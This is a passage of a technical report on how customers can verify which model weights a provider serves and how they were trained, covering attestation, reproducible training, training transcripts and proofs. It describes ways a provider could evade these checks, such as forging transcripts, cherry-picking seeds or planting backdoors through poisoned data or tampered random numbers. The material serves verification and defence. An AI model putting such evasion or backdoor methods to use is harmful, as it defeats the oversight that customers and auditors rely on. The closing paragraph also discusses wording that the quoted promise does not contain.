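When a model's weights are closed, a customer cannot run the promised model and has to compare the hosted model's replies with older ones. The customer could save a few thousand replies from its trials in April and collect new ones in June. The April replies show how the model behaved when the customer chose it, but they don't show that the provider was serving the logged weights at the time.

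### Different models for different customers

Suppose the provider keeps its promise to everyone except the supplier in the agreement, which receives new weights that bargain harder. Random audits across all customers are unlikely to find this. If an affected share p of conversations would each fail an audit, n random audits find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

For p = 1%, 299 audits give a 95% chance of detection. If only one conversation in 10,000 is affected, the same chance requires about 30,000 audits. Someone in an affected conversation might need only one audit, so the right to challenge a reply should belong to the people who rely on it and not only to an appointed auditor.

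Attestation protects customers who check it on every connection. The attestation must include the enclave's public key, and the customer's software must encrypt each request to that key so that no other machine can read it. If some customers don't check, the provider can send their requests to unattested servers. Software can prevent this by checking automatically, as Apple's devices do.

The buyer also has to rely on the supplier, which is the provider's customer. The supplier will not complain about a change it asked for, and it can withhold any evidence it receives. The buyer could require in the agreement that the enclave sign every message from the supplier's agent, and the buyer's agent could then reject any unsigned message. This works only if the supplier's agent sends the model's output unedited.

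Receipts and proofs are harder to pass on. In the systems described above, checking a proof requires the request as well as the reply, and here the request includes the supplier's private instructions to its agent. The supplier would have to show these to an auditor whom both companies trust, or use a proof that hides them. Unlike Liu's committed features, however, a proof ties the reply itself to the weights, so the provider cannot pass the check by running the promised model alongside the one it serves.

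A customer running statistical tests sees only the replies to its own requests, so the buyer could learn nothing about the supplier's agent from a thousand clean results obtained by other customers. The buyer could test the agent it deals with by repeating its own trials, as long as the test claims look like real ones, but because the results are noisy, it would detect only a fairly large change in behaviour.

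Whichever method the buyer uses, it should take the expected digest from the witnessed public log. If the provider supplied the digest privately, it could give each customer the digest of whatever model that customer receives, and every check would succeed.

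## Making training reproducible bit for bit

Attestation, audits and proofs can link a running server to a log entry, but they do not show how the provider made the weights. The provider in the supply agreement also promised to produce any new weights by a stated procedure. An outsider could check this by repeating the procedure and comparing the two sets of weights, but only if an honest repetition produces the same weights. Software developers already check programs this way.

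### Reproducible builds

A compiler turns source code into the program that users run, so reading the source code gives little protection if an attacker has altered the machine that compiles it. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit.

When a program's build is reproducible, independent parties can compile it themselves and compare digests. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that this lets them agree on the correct result and treat any copy that differs as suspect. An attacker would have to corrupt every party's machine in the same way to escape notice.

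*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes applying this practice to AI models. Training resembles compiling in that it turns code, data and settings into weights. But the weights also depend on the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. Even if a developer publishes every input, a second run may not produce the same weights. Small details of the build environment changed the quantised files described earlier, and a training run has far more such details.

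### Three levels of reproducibility

People who call a training run reproducible may mean any of three things:

- Similar scores: someone who repeats the recipe gets a model that performs about as well.
- Identical bytes on the same system: a second run on the same hardware and software gives exactly the same weights. Engineers usually call this determinism.
- Identical bytes across hardware: the weights are the same even on a different kind of chip.

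Retraining most open models produces only a model with similar scores. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples, though their developers published the weights, data and recipes. Anyone who follows one of these recipes ends up with slightly different weights and cannot tell whether rounding or undisclosed training data caused the difference. This matters because a few harmful training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

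Deterministic training removes the doubt only for an outsider who can closely recreate the provider's system. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, warns that results can change with the number of GPUs, the way the work is divided among them, or the version of a library. An outsider without access to the same cluster needs training that produces identical bytes on different hardware.

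### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most of the arithmetic in training with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

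Both lines add the same three numbers in a different order. Training consists largely of long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of many results. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can spread through the whole model.

The problem gets worse at lower precision, which developers use to make training cheaper. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) counted how many of Qwen3-8B's predicted tokens changed when they divided the model among four GPUs instead of two. The count was 18 times as high with a 4-bit format as with a 16-bit one.

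### Following the differences through a training run

#### Random numbers and data

Before the first step, the software chooses random starting weights and shuffles the training data. Engineers can fix the seed, the number a random number generator starts from, but this works reliably only within one platform. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, on NVIDIA's GPUs and on Apple's. Their software instead calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the same seed gives the same numbers on any hardware.

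The order of the data can also change with the number of machines, because ordinary software gives each machine its own share to shuffle. Donaghy and colleagues arranged all the text for their model, OPEN-1B, in a single sequence before dividing it among the machines.

#### Sums on one GPU

Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions. A GPU splits each long sum in this pass among its cores and then combines the partial results, an operation known as a reduction. The order in which it combines them depends on the kernel, the small program that performs the operation. Training software often measures the speed of several kernels and picks the fastest, so two runs with the same settings may use different ones. The choice of kernel can also depend on how many examples the GPU processes together, which is why batch size affected the replies about Feynman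 described earlier.

The backward pass then calculates how each weight should change. Some of its kernels use atomic additions, in which many cores add to the same running total, each as soon as its result is ready. The order depends on which core finishes first, so it can differ between two runs on the same machine. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic additions, but the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, often does. One widely used kernel avoids them by repeating some calculations, which takes 40% more arithmetic.

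*DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention can reduce throughput (work done per second) by up to 37.9%. Its improved scheduling made the deterministic backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

#### Communication and software updates

Large runs divide the work among many GPUs, which add up their results over a network. The communication software chooses a pattern for these additions based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at ByteDance spent three days tracing a mismatch between two runs to the network layout.

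An outsider may want to repeat a training run months later, after the software has changed. Keeping a copy of the training program may not be enough to reproduce it exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that the GPU's driver sometimes translates a program into machine code as it loads. A new driver can therefore change the results of an old program.

#### Different or faulty chips

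Fixing the order of every sum still doesn't guarantee identical results on different chips. Programs compiled for different chips may differ in their use of contraction, which also affected the quantised files. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Rhyner and colleagues add that chips from different manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision arithmetic differently.

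Faulty chips cause a more awkward problem, because they can make a provider that followed its stated procedure look as if it hadn't. Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines at ByteDance that silently produced wrong numbers even though they had passed the manufacturers' health checks. In one case, a fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the repeat left out the faulty machine. If a provider's weights contain such an error, an honest outsider who repeats the run on healthy machines will get different weights.

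### Reinforcement learning and live environments

After learning from existing text, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a program scores their answers. Those answers become part of the training data, so reproducing the run also requires reproducing every answer.

Hu, Huang and colleagues added a mode for this to verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, updated in June 2026, explain that the software has to control five things:

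- the mathematical operations, for which it selects deterministic versions where they exist;
- the settings, which it passes to every process on every machine;
- the generation of answers, which must not depend on what else is in the batch and needs a fixed seed for each request;
- the order of requests and the server that handles each one;
- any separate model that scores the answers, which has to handle one request at a time.

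Throughput typically falls by 10–30%, and by considerably more if a separate model does the scoring. The developers' full test trains a model with 0.5 billion weights for five steps and compares the scores from two runs. Matching scores are weaker evidence than matching weights, since two slightly different models could earn the same scores.

The mode doesn't work for agents that use external tools over several turns. The tools take a different amount of time in each run, so the model's requests arrive in a different order. Hu and colleagues consider this variation inherent to such tasks. A tool may also return a different result, for instance if a web page has changed since the first run.

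A model like the supplier's agent might well learn to negotiate in this kind of training. Its provider could record every conversation and tool response, then let an outsider repeat only the weight updates. The outsider would have to trust that the recordings were genuine, but could check how the provider had used them to update the weights.

### What engineers have achieved

#### Fixed order and exact sums

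*RepDL*, an open-source library from Microsoft, fixes the order of operations and enforces correct rounding. A correctly rounded operation returns the representable number closest to the exact answer, so every chip should give the same result. Chips usually round a single addition or multiplication correctly, but their results often differ slightly for functions such as exponentials. Rhyner and colleagues compared many such systems and list RepDL's slowdown as unreported.

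Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels (2025), which made the replies about Feynman identical, address only the variation caused by batch size. For matrix multiplication, they use the same method for every batch, which reduces speed by about 20%. For attention, they fix the size of each part of a sum and let the number of parts vary. For example, a sum of 1,000 numbers always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, even when four equal parts would suit the GPU better.

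These kernels also helped with a problem in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through when the developers ignored this mismatch. It went smoothly when they either made the two programs match exactly or used a standard statistical correction.

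vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes similar work with the training software TorchTitan. The two programs matched bit for bit while training Qwen3 1.7B on a single machine, but the run took 2.4 times as long. The model also earned higher scores than it did without exact matching. Such a match shows that two programs agree within one run. An outsider who wants to repeat the run also needs the same data, seeds and order of updates.

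Donaghy and colleagues went further and made training itself identical on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and two kinds of ordinary processor. Where the chips differ, their software limits all of them to what the most limited one can do, so every chip treats numbers very close to zero as zero. They used it to train OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights. Rhyner and colleagues put the running time of this method at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training.

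Rhyner and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by making sums exact, so that the order no longer matters. The sum 100,000,001 in the earlier example needs 27 binary digits, so a running total with 27 digits instead of 24 would have given the answer 1 in either order. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that their sums usually fit into 24. In a test on Qwen3-8B, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results fit into 24 digits. The software uses quick checks to confirm which ordinary results are exact and recalculates the others with a slower method. It uses the slower method from the start for attention and most of the backward pass, where the quick checks rarely succeed.

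After 200 training steps, the model's state was identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. In tests on AMD GPUs with three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, reproducible training on larger inputs took 11.8–60.5% longer than ordinary 4-bit training but was still faster than ordinary 16-bit training. On smaller inputs, it took up to 77.3% longer than ordinary 4-bit training.

| System | What stays identical | Largest model reported here | Cost |
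|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan | The programs that generate answers and update weights | 1.7 billion weights | 2.4 times as long |
| verl | Scores in repeated runs | 0.5 billion (supplied test) | 10–30% lower throughput, or worse |
| OPEN-1B's software | Training on several kinds of chip | 1.61 billion | 5.2–6.8 times as long |
| CertiSum | Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs | 8 billion, for 200 steps | 11.8–77.3% longer |

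The provider has to accept this slowdown in its original run, because an outsider can match the weights only if the provider trained them with reproducible software. At the rates in the table, a training run that normally takes 30 days would take 156 to 204 days with OPEN-1B's software, or about 34 to 53 days with CertiSum.

#### Production systems at ByteDance and DeepSeek

ByteDance uses bitwise comparison to find faults in much larger runs. Its OpGuard system, which Zhou and colleagues describe, compares a suspect run with a reference run that uses the same data and seeds. It records a short fingerprint of the numbers before and after each main operation and reports the first place where the runs differ. The engineers hold harmless sources of variation, such as the network pattern, constant and treat any remaining difference as a possible bug.

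In one run on a thousand GPUs, a warning appeared after more than 3,000 steps, and engineers spent five days looking for the cause. With OpGuard, they traced it in about 15 minutes to a faulty kernel that occasionally corrupted a few numbers. ByteDance has used the system on as many as 512 processors. Continuous monitoring for faulty hardware adds about 1% to the running time, while the most thorough mode nearly doubles it. OpGuard shows that two large runs can match exactly for long stretches, but it does not make a whole run reproducible, and ByteDance built it for its own engineers.

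DeepSeek describes a more ambitious effort in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company says that it wrote deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for all stages of training and for serving the model, with "minimal performance overhead". The report explains how the company dealt with several causes of variation:

- In the backward pass of attention, each group of cores adds its results to a separate total, and the GPU then combines the totals in a fixed order.
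- The model sends each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, which may be on different GPUs. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens beforehand and gives each sending GPU its own space in memory, so the order of arrival does not matter.
- When the model generates text, one attention kernel uses a single group of cores for each sequence, and another spreads a sequence over several groups so that none stand idle. Both add the numbers in the same order.

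DeepSeek also says its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as a standard method in most major cases. These are the company's own claims about repeated runs on its own systems, and the kernels alone don't give outsiders the training data.

Reproducibility depends heavily on the particular software. When AMD tested eight layers of DeepSeek-V4, two groups of kernels in its software gave different results from one run to the next, even with deterministic settings turned on. AMD found a combination of settings that worked, but it fits into memory only with short texts. This does not contradict DeepSeek's report, because AMD tested different kernels. Still, someone with the model's design and DeepSeek's data could get different weights by using AMD's software.

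### The dispute over the cost of determinism

In 2026, specialists disagreed about whether deterministic training was already normal practice or would require companies to rebuild their software completely. *DASH* describes it as "increasingly adopted as a standard practice for industry". Hatta cites the US Software Engineering Institute's view that people often exaggerate how unpredictable machine learning is. DeepSeek wanted determinism for its own purposes, to find bugs and keep training stable, which also supports the first view. The overhead can also be small. Rhyner and colleagues list only 2% for deterministic runs with NVIDIA's Megatron Core, as long as the system stays the same.

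The evidence is strongest for inference, the use of a trained model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results whenever the type of GPU, the software, the quantisation and the division of work among GPUs stayed the same. Keeping results identical when these conditions change is harder, but methods for doing so are improving. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results for one common type of layer on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. *Detent* (2026) presents a way to make replies independent of the batch at close to normal speed.

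Sceptics reply that training is reproducible only if every component is deterministic at the same time, including the data pipeline, the network and each custom kernel. Some operations have no deterministic version, and verl's software only gives a warning when it runs one. Chip makers keep much of their code closed, so a provider can't fix it. The provider would also have to freeze all its software or retest everything after each update.

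Zhou and colleagues call determinism throughout the system "too costly, if not infeasible" for production, especially when a company mixes GPU generations. AMD and the developers of verl both recommend their deterministic modes for debugging and advise against using them in production. AMD also turns its mode off in its examples for mixture-of-experts models, because the mode disables the fast kernels those models need.

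The two sides are often talking about different levels of reproducibility. A company can now expect to repeat a stretch of training on its own cluster, with a slowdown that ranges from negligible to more than a third, and this is enough to find a bug a few days later. The sceptics are more convincing when they doubt that outsiders can repeat the training, since outsiders may try months later with different machines and newer drivers. CertiSum suggests that the overhead of supporting outsiders could be much lower, but its 200 steps are far fewer than a full training run needs.

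### Whether outsiders have reproduced a frontier-scale run

No outsider appears to have retrained a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, and obtained identical weights. The nearest precedent is Google's language model PaLM. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google could resume PaLM's training from any checkpoint and get bitwise identical results. Google was repeating its own work, and it had to control all the hardware and software tightly to do so. Hatta mentions an earlier study that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial, but notes that the cost of retraining makes this especially hard for large language models.

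Secrecy is at least as large an obstacle. Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish the data and code an outsider would need to repeat the training, and many that release their weights keep some of the data private. A provider could give an auditor private access, but repeating the whole run would still take at least about as much computing as the original.

OPEN-1B's developers published everything needed to repeat its training, but the full run takes too much compute for one machine. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps so that many people could each repeat a small part of it.

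## Checking how a set of weights was trained

When the provider in the supply agreement prepares version 8 of its model, it could save checkpoints as OPEN-1B's developers did. Outsiders could then check, piece by piece, whether version 8 came from the weights of version 7 and the declared code and data.

Testing the finished model would not settle how it was trained. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered parts of an image classifier's training so that it would mislabel ten chosen pictures. All ten changes worked, but the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

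### Keeping a training transcript

A training transcript is a record from which others can rerun any part of the training. The details vary, but a careful version works like this:

1. Before training, the provider publishes digests of the starting weights, the code and the data. It also fixes the settings, the random seed and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each one holds everything needed to continue from that point, including the weights, the state of the random number generator and the running averages that many training methods keep for each weight.
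3. When training ends, the provider builds a Merkle tree over the checkpoints and publishes the root.
4. A checker picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. The random choice depends on a number that nobody could have known before step 3, such as the output of a public lottery.
5. For each chosen segment, the provider hands over both checkpoints, the data used between them and the inclusion proofs. The checker reruns the segment from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

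The first segment must start from the declared weights, each later one must start where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the weights in the public log. Otherwise, a provider could show the transcript of an honest run and release a different model. Su and colleagues build this rule into their system. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SciCheck* that their design still lacks it.

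Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage. If a checkpoint holds three 32-bit numbers for each of 400 billion weights, it takes up about 4.8 TB, and 1,000 of them take up 4.8 PB. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by having the trainer commit to its checkpoints after each pass through the data. The checker immediately picks which segments to check, and the trainer deletes the rest, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. But if the checker picks a fixed total number of segments, the trainer knows when the checker has made its last pick and can safely fake everything after it. Giving every segment its own independent chance of selection would remove this weakness.

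### How many segments to check

Suppose m of a run's n segments are false and the checker reruns k of them. The chance of finding at least one false segment is

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a run of 1,000 segments, this gives:

| False segments | Chance of detection when checking 100 | When checking 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
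| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore likely to catch a provider that skips a tenth of the training to save money, but likely to miss one that tampers with a single segment, which might be enough to plant a backdoor.

Several outsiders can check more segments by dividing up the work. If ten people each pick 100 of the 1,000 segments at random, the chance that none of them checks a given segment is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If they split the list instead, they check every segment, and each person repeats only a tenth of the original computation. Anyone with the data can rerun a disputed segment, so nobody has to rely on another person's report of a failure.

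Nguyen and colleagues tested the theory on small networks of up to 500,000 weights. When a trainer had faked 10% of a run and the checker picked 10 segments, the theory predicted that at most 35% of such runs would pass. In practice, 31% to 49% passed, depending on the type of network. The highest figure came from only 45 runs, and chance in which segments were picked explains nearly all of the excess. Checking 29 segments would catch at least 95% of such runs.

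They also tried to detect cheating without rerunning any training, by looking for odd patterns in the statistics that a trainer reports for each step. This failed against a trainer that filled the gaps with slightly altered copies of its own genuine statistics. The best detector ranked a faked run as more suspicious than an honest one only 56% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

### Telling a false segment from a rounding difference

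If training is bitwise reproducible, the checker only has to compare digests. Ordinary training isn't, so a checker who reruns an honest segment on a different GPU will usually get slightly different weights.

Proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, accepts a rerun that ends close enough to the recorded weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that researchers later showed a dishonest trainer can forge transcripts that pass this test.

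*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes proof-of-training-data, a method to make forgery harder. It relies on models' tendency to fit examples unusually well for a while after training on them, so a checkpoint should show traces of the data that the transcript lists immediately before it. Srivastava and colleagues say the method withstands several known forgeries but covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and that models may not always overfit in this way. The checker also needs the entire dataset.

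When Su and colleagues adapted this kind of test, 86% of their targeted manipulations of a language model passed, the same share that succeeded with no check. Their comparison included only the core test, so the full method might do better.

#### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between GPUs' results instead of tolerating them. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results of each layer to 32 bits. Two GPUs nearly always round to the same number, because their results differ only in the last few digits. Occasionally, though, one result rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice when the two would otherwise differ. In tests, the auditor had to do this about 20 to 25 times per training step. The final weights were identical on three types of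 NVIDIA GPU.

The method is "optimistic" because the customer accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the whole run, builds its own Merkle tree over the checkpoints and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, the auditor and trainer work down their trees to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning a single segment. A trainer that refuses to cooperate fails the audit.

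Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The largest model tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and its rounding record took up about 20 MB per step. At least one auditor has to be honest and able to afford the full training run.

The rounding record also gives the trainer a little freedom to cheat. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use and finds n close calls, it can choose among 2<sup>n</sup> slightly different models, all of which would pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because all of these models come from the declared data and settings.

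Newer software may make the rounding record unnecessary. CertiSum and OPEN-1B's software produce the same bytes on chips from different manufacturers, so an auditor has no differences to correct.

#### Setting a limit on honest differences

OVIG is meant for companies that don't train with such software, which is most of them. It compares gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight next. Before the run, somebody measures how much honest reruns differ across several GPUs. The experiments used nine NVIDIA models and one from AMD. OVIG sets limits at three times the measured differences, with separate limits for small, medium and large differences, because a single average might hide a large change to a few weights.

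Su and colleagues altered segments in several ways, such as leaving out part of the data or using lower precision, and OVIG rejected all of them. When the researchers measured the limits on one dataset or type of GPU and applied them to another, OVIG rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

With longer segments, the provider stores fewer checkpoints for checking, but differences that arise in honest training have more time to grow. With segments of 2,000 steps, a distance test like the one in proof-of-learning accepted every targeted manipulation of the language model Qwen3-4B, while OVIG accepted none. OVIG did allow tiny deviations, but they were far too small to change the predictions the attacker had chosen. The main tests of this kind covered 100 steps, so they don't show whether permitted deviations could add up over a much longer run.

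Su and colleagues estimate that checking a run of a million steps with OVIG adds 14.3% to the computing. A committee of five reruns 25 of the run's 500 segments. The provider stores only about 46 GB of checkpoints because it trains just 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights. The committee would miss a single altered segment 95% of the time, so OVIG also relies on a deposit that the provider loses if it is caught. Most of the committee must be honest, and all its members can see the training data.

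### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let anyone check the training without seeing the data or rerunning anything. But the provider has to prove every calculation in every step, including the backward pass, which is extremely slow. Kaizen, a system from 2024, was demonstrated on an image network with 10 million weights, according to Srivastava and colleagues. They report that Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images, compared with 6 seconds for their own method on a similar task. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's time as 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days.

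More recent systems focus on fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents proofs of the whole fine-tuning process for language models with billions of weights, provided that only a small adapter is trained. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties the proof to a committed dataset and a policy on its use. The proof fails if the trainer adds a forbidden example, skips an update or exceeds a quota for some kind of data. Outsiders see digests of the starting and final weights, but not the examples.

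These systems could suit a provider that updates a model by adding an adapter, but they don't make it practical to prove how the original model was trained. Liang and colleagues still describe proving that as "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale".

Liang and colleagues' method lets a provider prove how well a model scores on test texts, which is easier than proving how it was trained. The provider first commits to the finished weights and an auditor then chooses the texts, so the provider can't tune the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

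Testing new weights could be useful to the buyer in the supply agreement, which needs to know how they behave before relying on them. But a good score gives almost no information about how the weights were trained, because the provider could reach the same score with undeclared data or different starting weights.

### Training records signed by hardware

Secure hardware can produce evidence about a training run as it happens, so nobody has to repeat the run to check it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration built by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. A security chip measures the machine's software and signs a certificate that links the digests of the training code and data to the digest of the resulting weights.

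Rounding differences do not matter here, because there is no second run to compare. The approach should therefore also suit reinforcement learning with live tools, which outsiders cannot repeat exactly. The measured software could record each tool's response, though AICert was not built for this. AICert handles only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and as of 2024 no third party had audited it.

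Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". That claim is too strong, since they also say the project has not yet addressed poisoned data. The certificate identifies the data, but someone still has to check whether the data is harmful.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) extends signed records to a model's whole history. At each stage, software in an enclave hashes all inputs and outputs, then signs a record that includes the hash of the previous stage's record. A modified version of Rekor stores these records, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back through testing and training to data preparation. Sharif's proposal uses a similar chain, but the provider can write the records itself.

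Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results, one version of which builds on Google's Gemma-2B. Training with Atlas took less than 8% longer. But their enclaves protected the ordinary processors, and they describe attesting GPUs as an unsolved problem. This is a large gap because GPUs do most of the computation in training a large model. Atlas also requires trust in the log's operator and does not address physical attacks. A large run may use thousands of GPUs, and Srivastava and colleagues write that a customer loses all protection if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one.

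The methods differ widely in how much they cost and in what the checker has to trust:

| Method | Largest model in the main tests | Cost | What the checker relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding record (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights | 1.2–1.4 times as long to train, plus a full rerun | One honest auditor |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion weights, of which 25 million were trained | 14.3% more computing (estimate) | An honest majority of the committee |
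| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | 500,000 weights | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining, for the checker | An honest checker |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | 15–22 minutes per step | The mathematics and the checking program |
| Atlas (Spoczynski and colleagues) | About 2 billion weights | Under 8% longer to train | The hardware and the log's operator |

SciCheck costs more than retraining because the checker first trains its own model for comparison. Rerunning the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds.

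### Commitments to the training data

A digest of the dataset stops the provider from swapping the dataset later, but doesn't reveal what it contains. The zero-knowledge set proposed by Meiklejohn and colleagues lets a provider prove whether a particular document is in the dataset. It places every document in a Merkle tree, at a position calculated from the document and a secret key. To show that a document is absent, the provider proves which position it would have had and that this position is empty.

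Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took only tens of microseconds to make or check. But the tree matches only exact copies. Changing one word in an article gives it a different position, so a proof that the article is absent does not rule out a nearly identical version.

A transcript can help show that the provider trained on the committed data, because the checker reruns segments of the training with that data, and extra or altered examples would normally lead to different weights. This confirms the commitment only for the segments checked. If the provider used a forbidden document in one segment and the checker reran a tenth of the segments, the check would miss it 90% of the time. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest covering the unchecked segments with a zero-knowledge proof of training, trusted hardware, or a regulator who can see all the data.

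### Faithful training on bad data

Every method described here checks whether the provider trained the weights as it declared. If the declared data contains a backdoor, an accurate rerun produces the same backdoor and the check passes.

SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had secretly given some examples the wrong labels, because the checker reran the segments with the right ones. If the wrong labels had been in the declared dataset, the trainer and the checker would both have used them and the results would have matched. If the data is published, outsiders can look for such examples, but a few may be hidden among billions of documents.

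Examining the finished weights may not reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find without a secret key. Whoever holds the key can change the model's answer to an input by altering the input slightly.

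One of their constructions is a particular problem for training transcripts. It applies to a simple type of classifier whose training starts by drawing random numbers. The trainer uses the declared algorithm and clean data, and tampers only with those random numbers. The backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. A checker who accepted the trainer's random numbers would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. The proof does not cover modern language models, but it gives checkers a good reason to ask where the random numbers came from.

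### Choosing among hidden runs

A provider can also cheat without tampering with any run. It can train many models in private, each with a different seed, and declare only the one it likes best, along with the genuine transcript of that run.

Suppose the supplier wants a tougher negotiator, and the share of valid claims that the agent accepts varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the shares are normally distributed, the toughest of 100 models will accept a share about 5 percentage points below the average. Fine-tuning 100 adapters and choosing the toughest may be cheap enough to be worthwhile, but training 100 large models from scratch rarely would be.

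The provider can rule out this trick by committing to the code, data and settings, then letting a public lottery choose the seed. This would also stop it from choosing convenient random numbers for a backdoor, as long as the code derives all its random numbers from that seed. But the provider might abandon a run whose result it disliked and declare a new one, so it should have to log every run before the seed is drawn. SciCheck has part of this arrangement, in that trainers post each candidate procedure before the official run and the ledger keeps both failures and successes.

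Even with a public seed, the provider can try 50 mixtures of training data in private and declare the one that makes the agent bargain hardest under almost any seed. Nguyen and colleagues say that SciCheck does not verify how a trainer arrived at its declared procedure. They deliberately allow private experiments because researchers seldom know the right settings in advance. A zero-knowledge proof or a signed hardware record of the final run would not reveal the earlier experiments either.

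The provider in the supply agreement could limit this freedom by stating its procedure in April, before it starts work on version 8. Fixing the data and settings more exactly would reduce what it can gain from private experiments, but would also make it harder to add new data or correct a mistake.

### Who can check secret data

Rerunning a segment requires the weights at its start and the data used in it. OVIG gives the committee both and offers no privacy. Srivastava and colleagues note that for a closed model, their method works only with auditors the provider is willing to show the weights to. The public will therefore be unable to rerun any segments for most commercial models.

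Hardware records can cover secret data, as in Atlas, which keeps the data inside the enclave and publishes only digests. The buyer could use these records to confirm that version 8 came from the dataset the provider declared in April. The buyer could not tell whether that dataset included thousands of examples of agents rejecting valid claims, because someone would have to read the data to find out.

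An auditor working inside the company could also read it and rerun segments, but the provider would probably admit only one or two. When anyone can check, one honest and careful person is enough to expose a false segment. But if the provider chooses a single auditor, the buyer has to rely on that auditor's honesty and ability to recognise harmful examples.

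## How to write a promise about future updates that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a promise only if its wording refers to something they can compare, such as a log entry, a date or a test score. The provider in the supply agreement has promised to freeze its model until 1 July, to give 30 days' notice of later changes, and to produce new weights by a stated procedure. Suppose it now adds the other two promises, to disclose every change and to keep old versions. The wordings below are meant to make these promises checkable for the hosted model negotiator, which is at version 7.

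### Freeze

> From 1 April to 30 June (UTC), we will use only the files and settings in log entry 7 to answer requests to negotiator.

The word "every" means the provider must keep the promise for all customers, not just most of them. Under the last clause, an outage is not a breach, because a freeze covers only which model answers. A customer that needs the model to be available has to ask for a separate promise.

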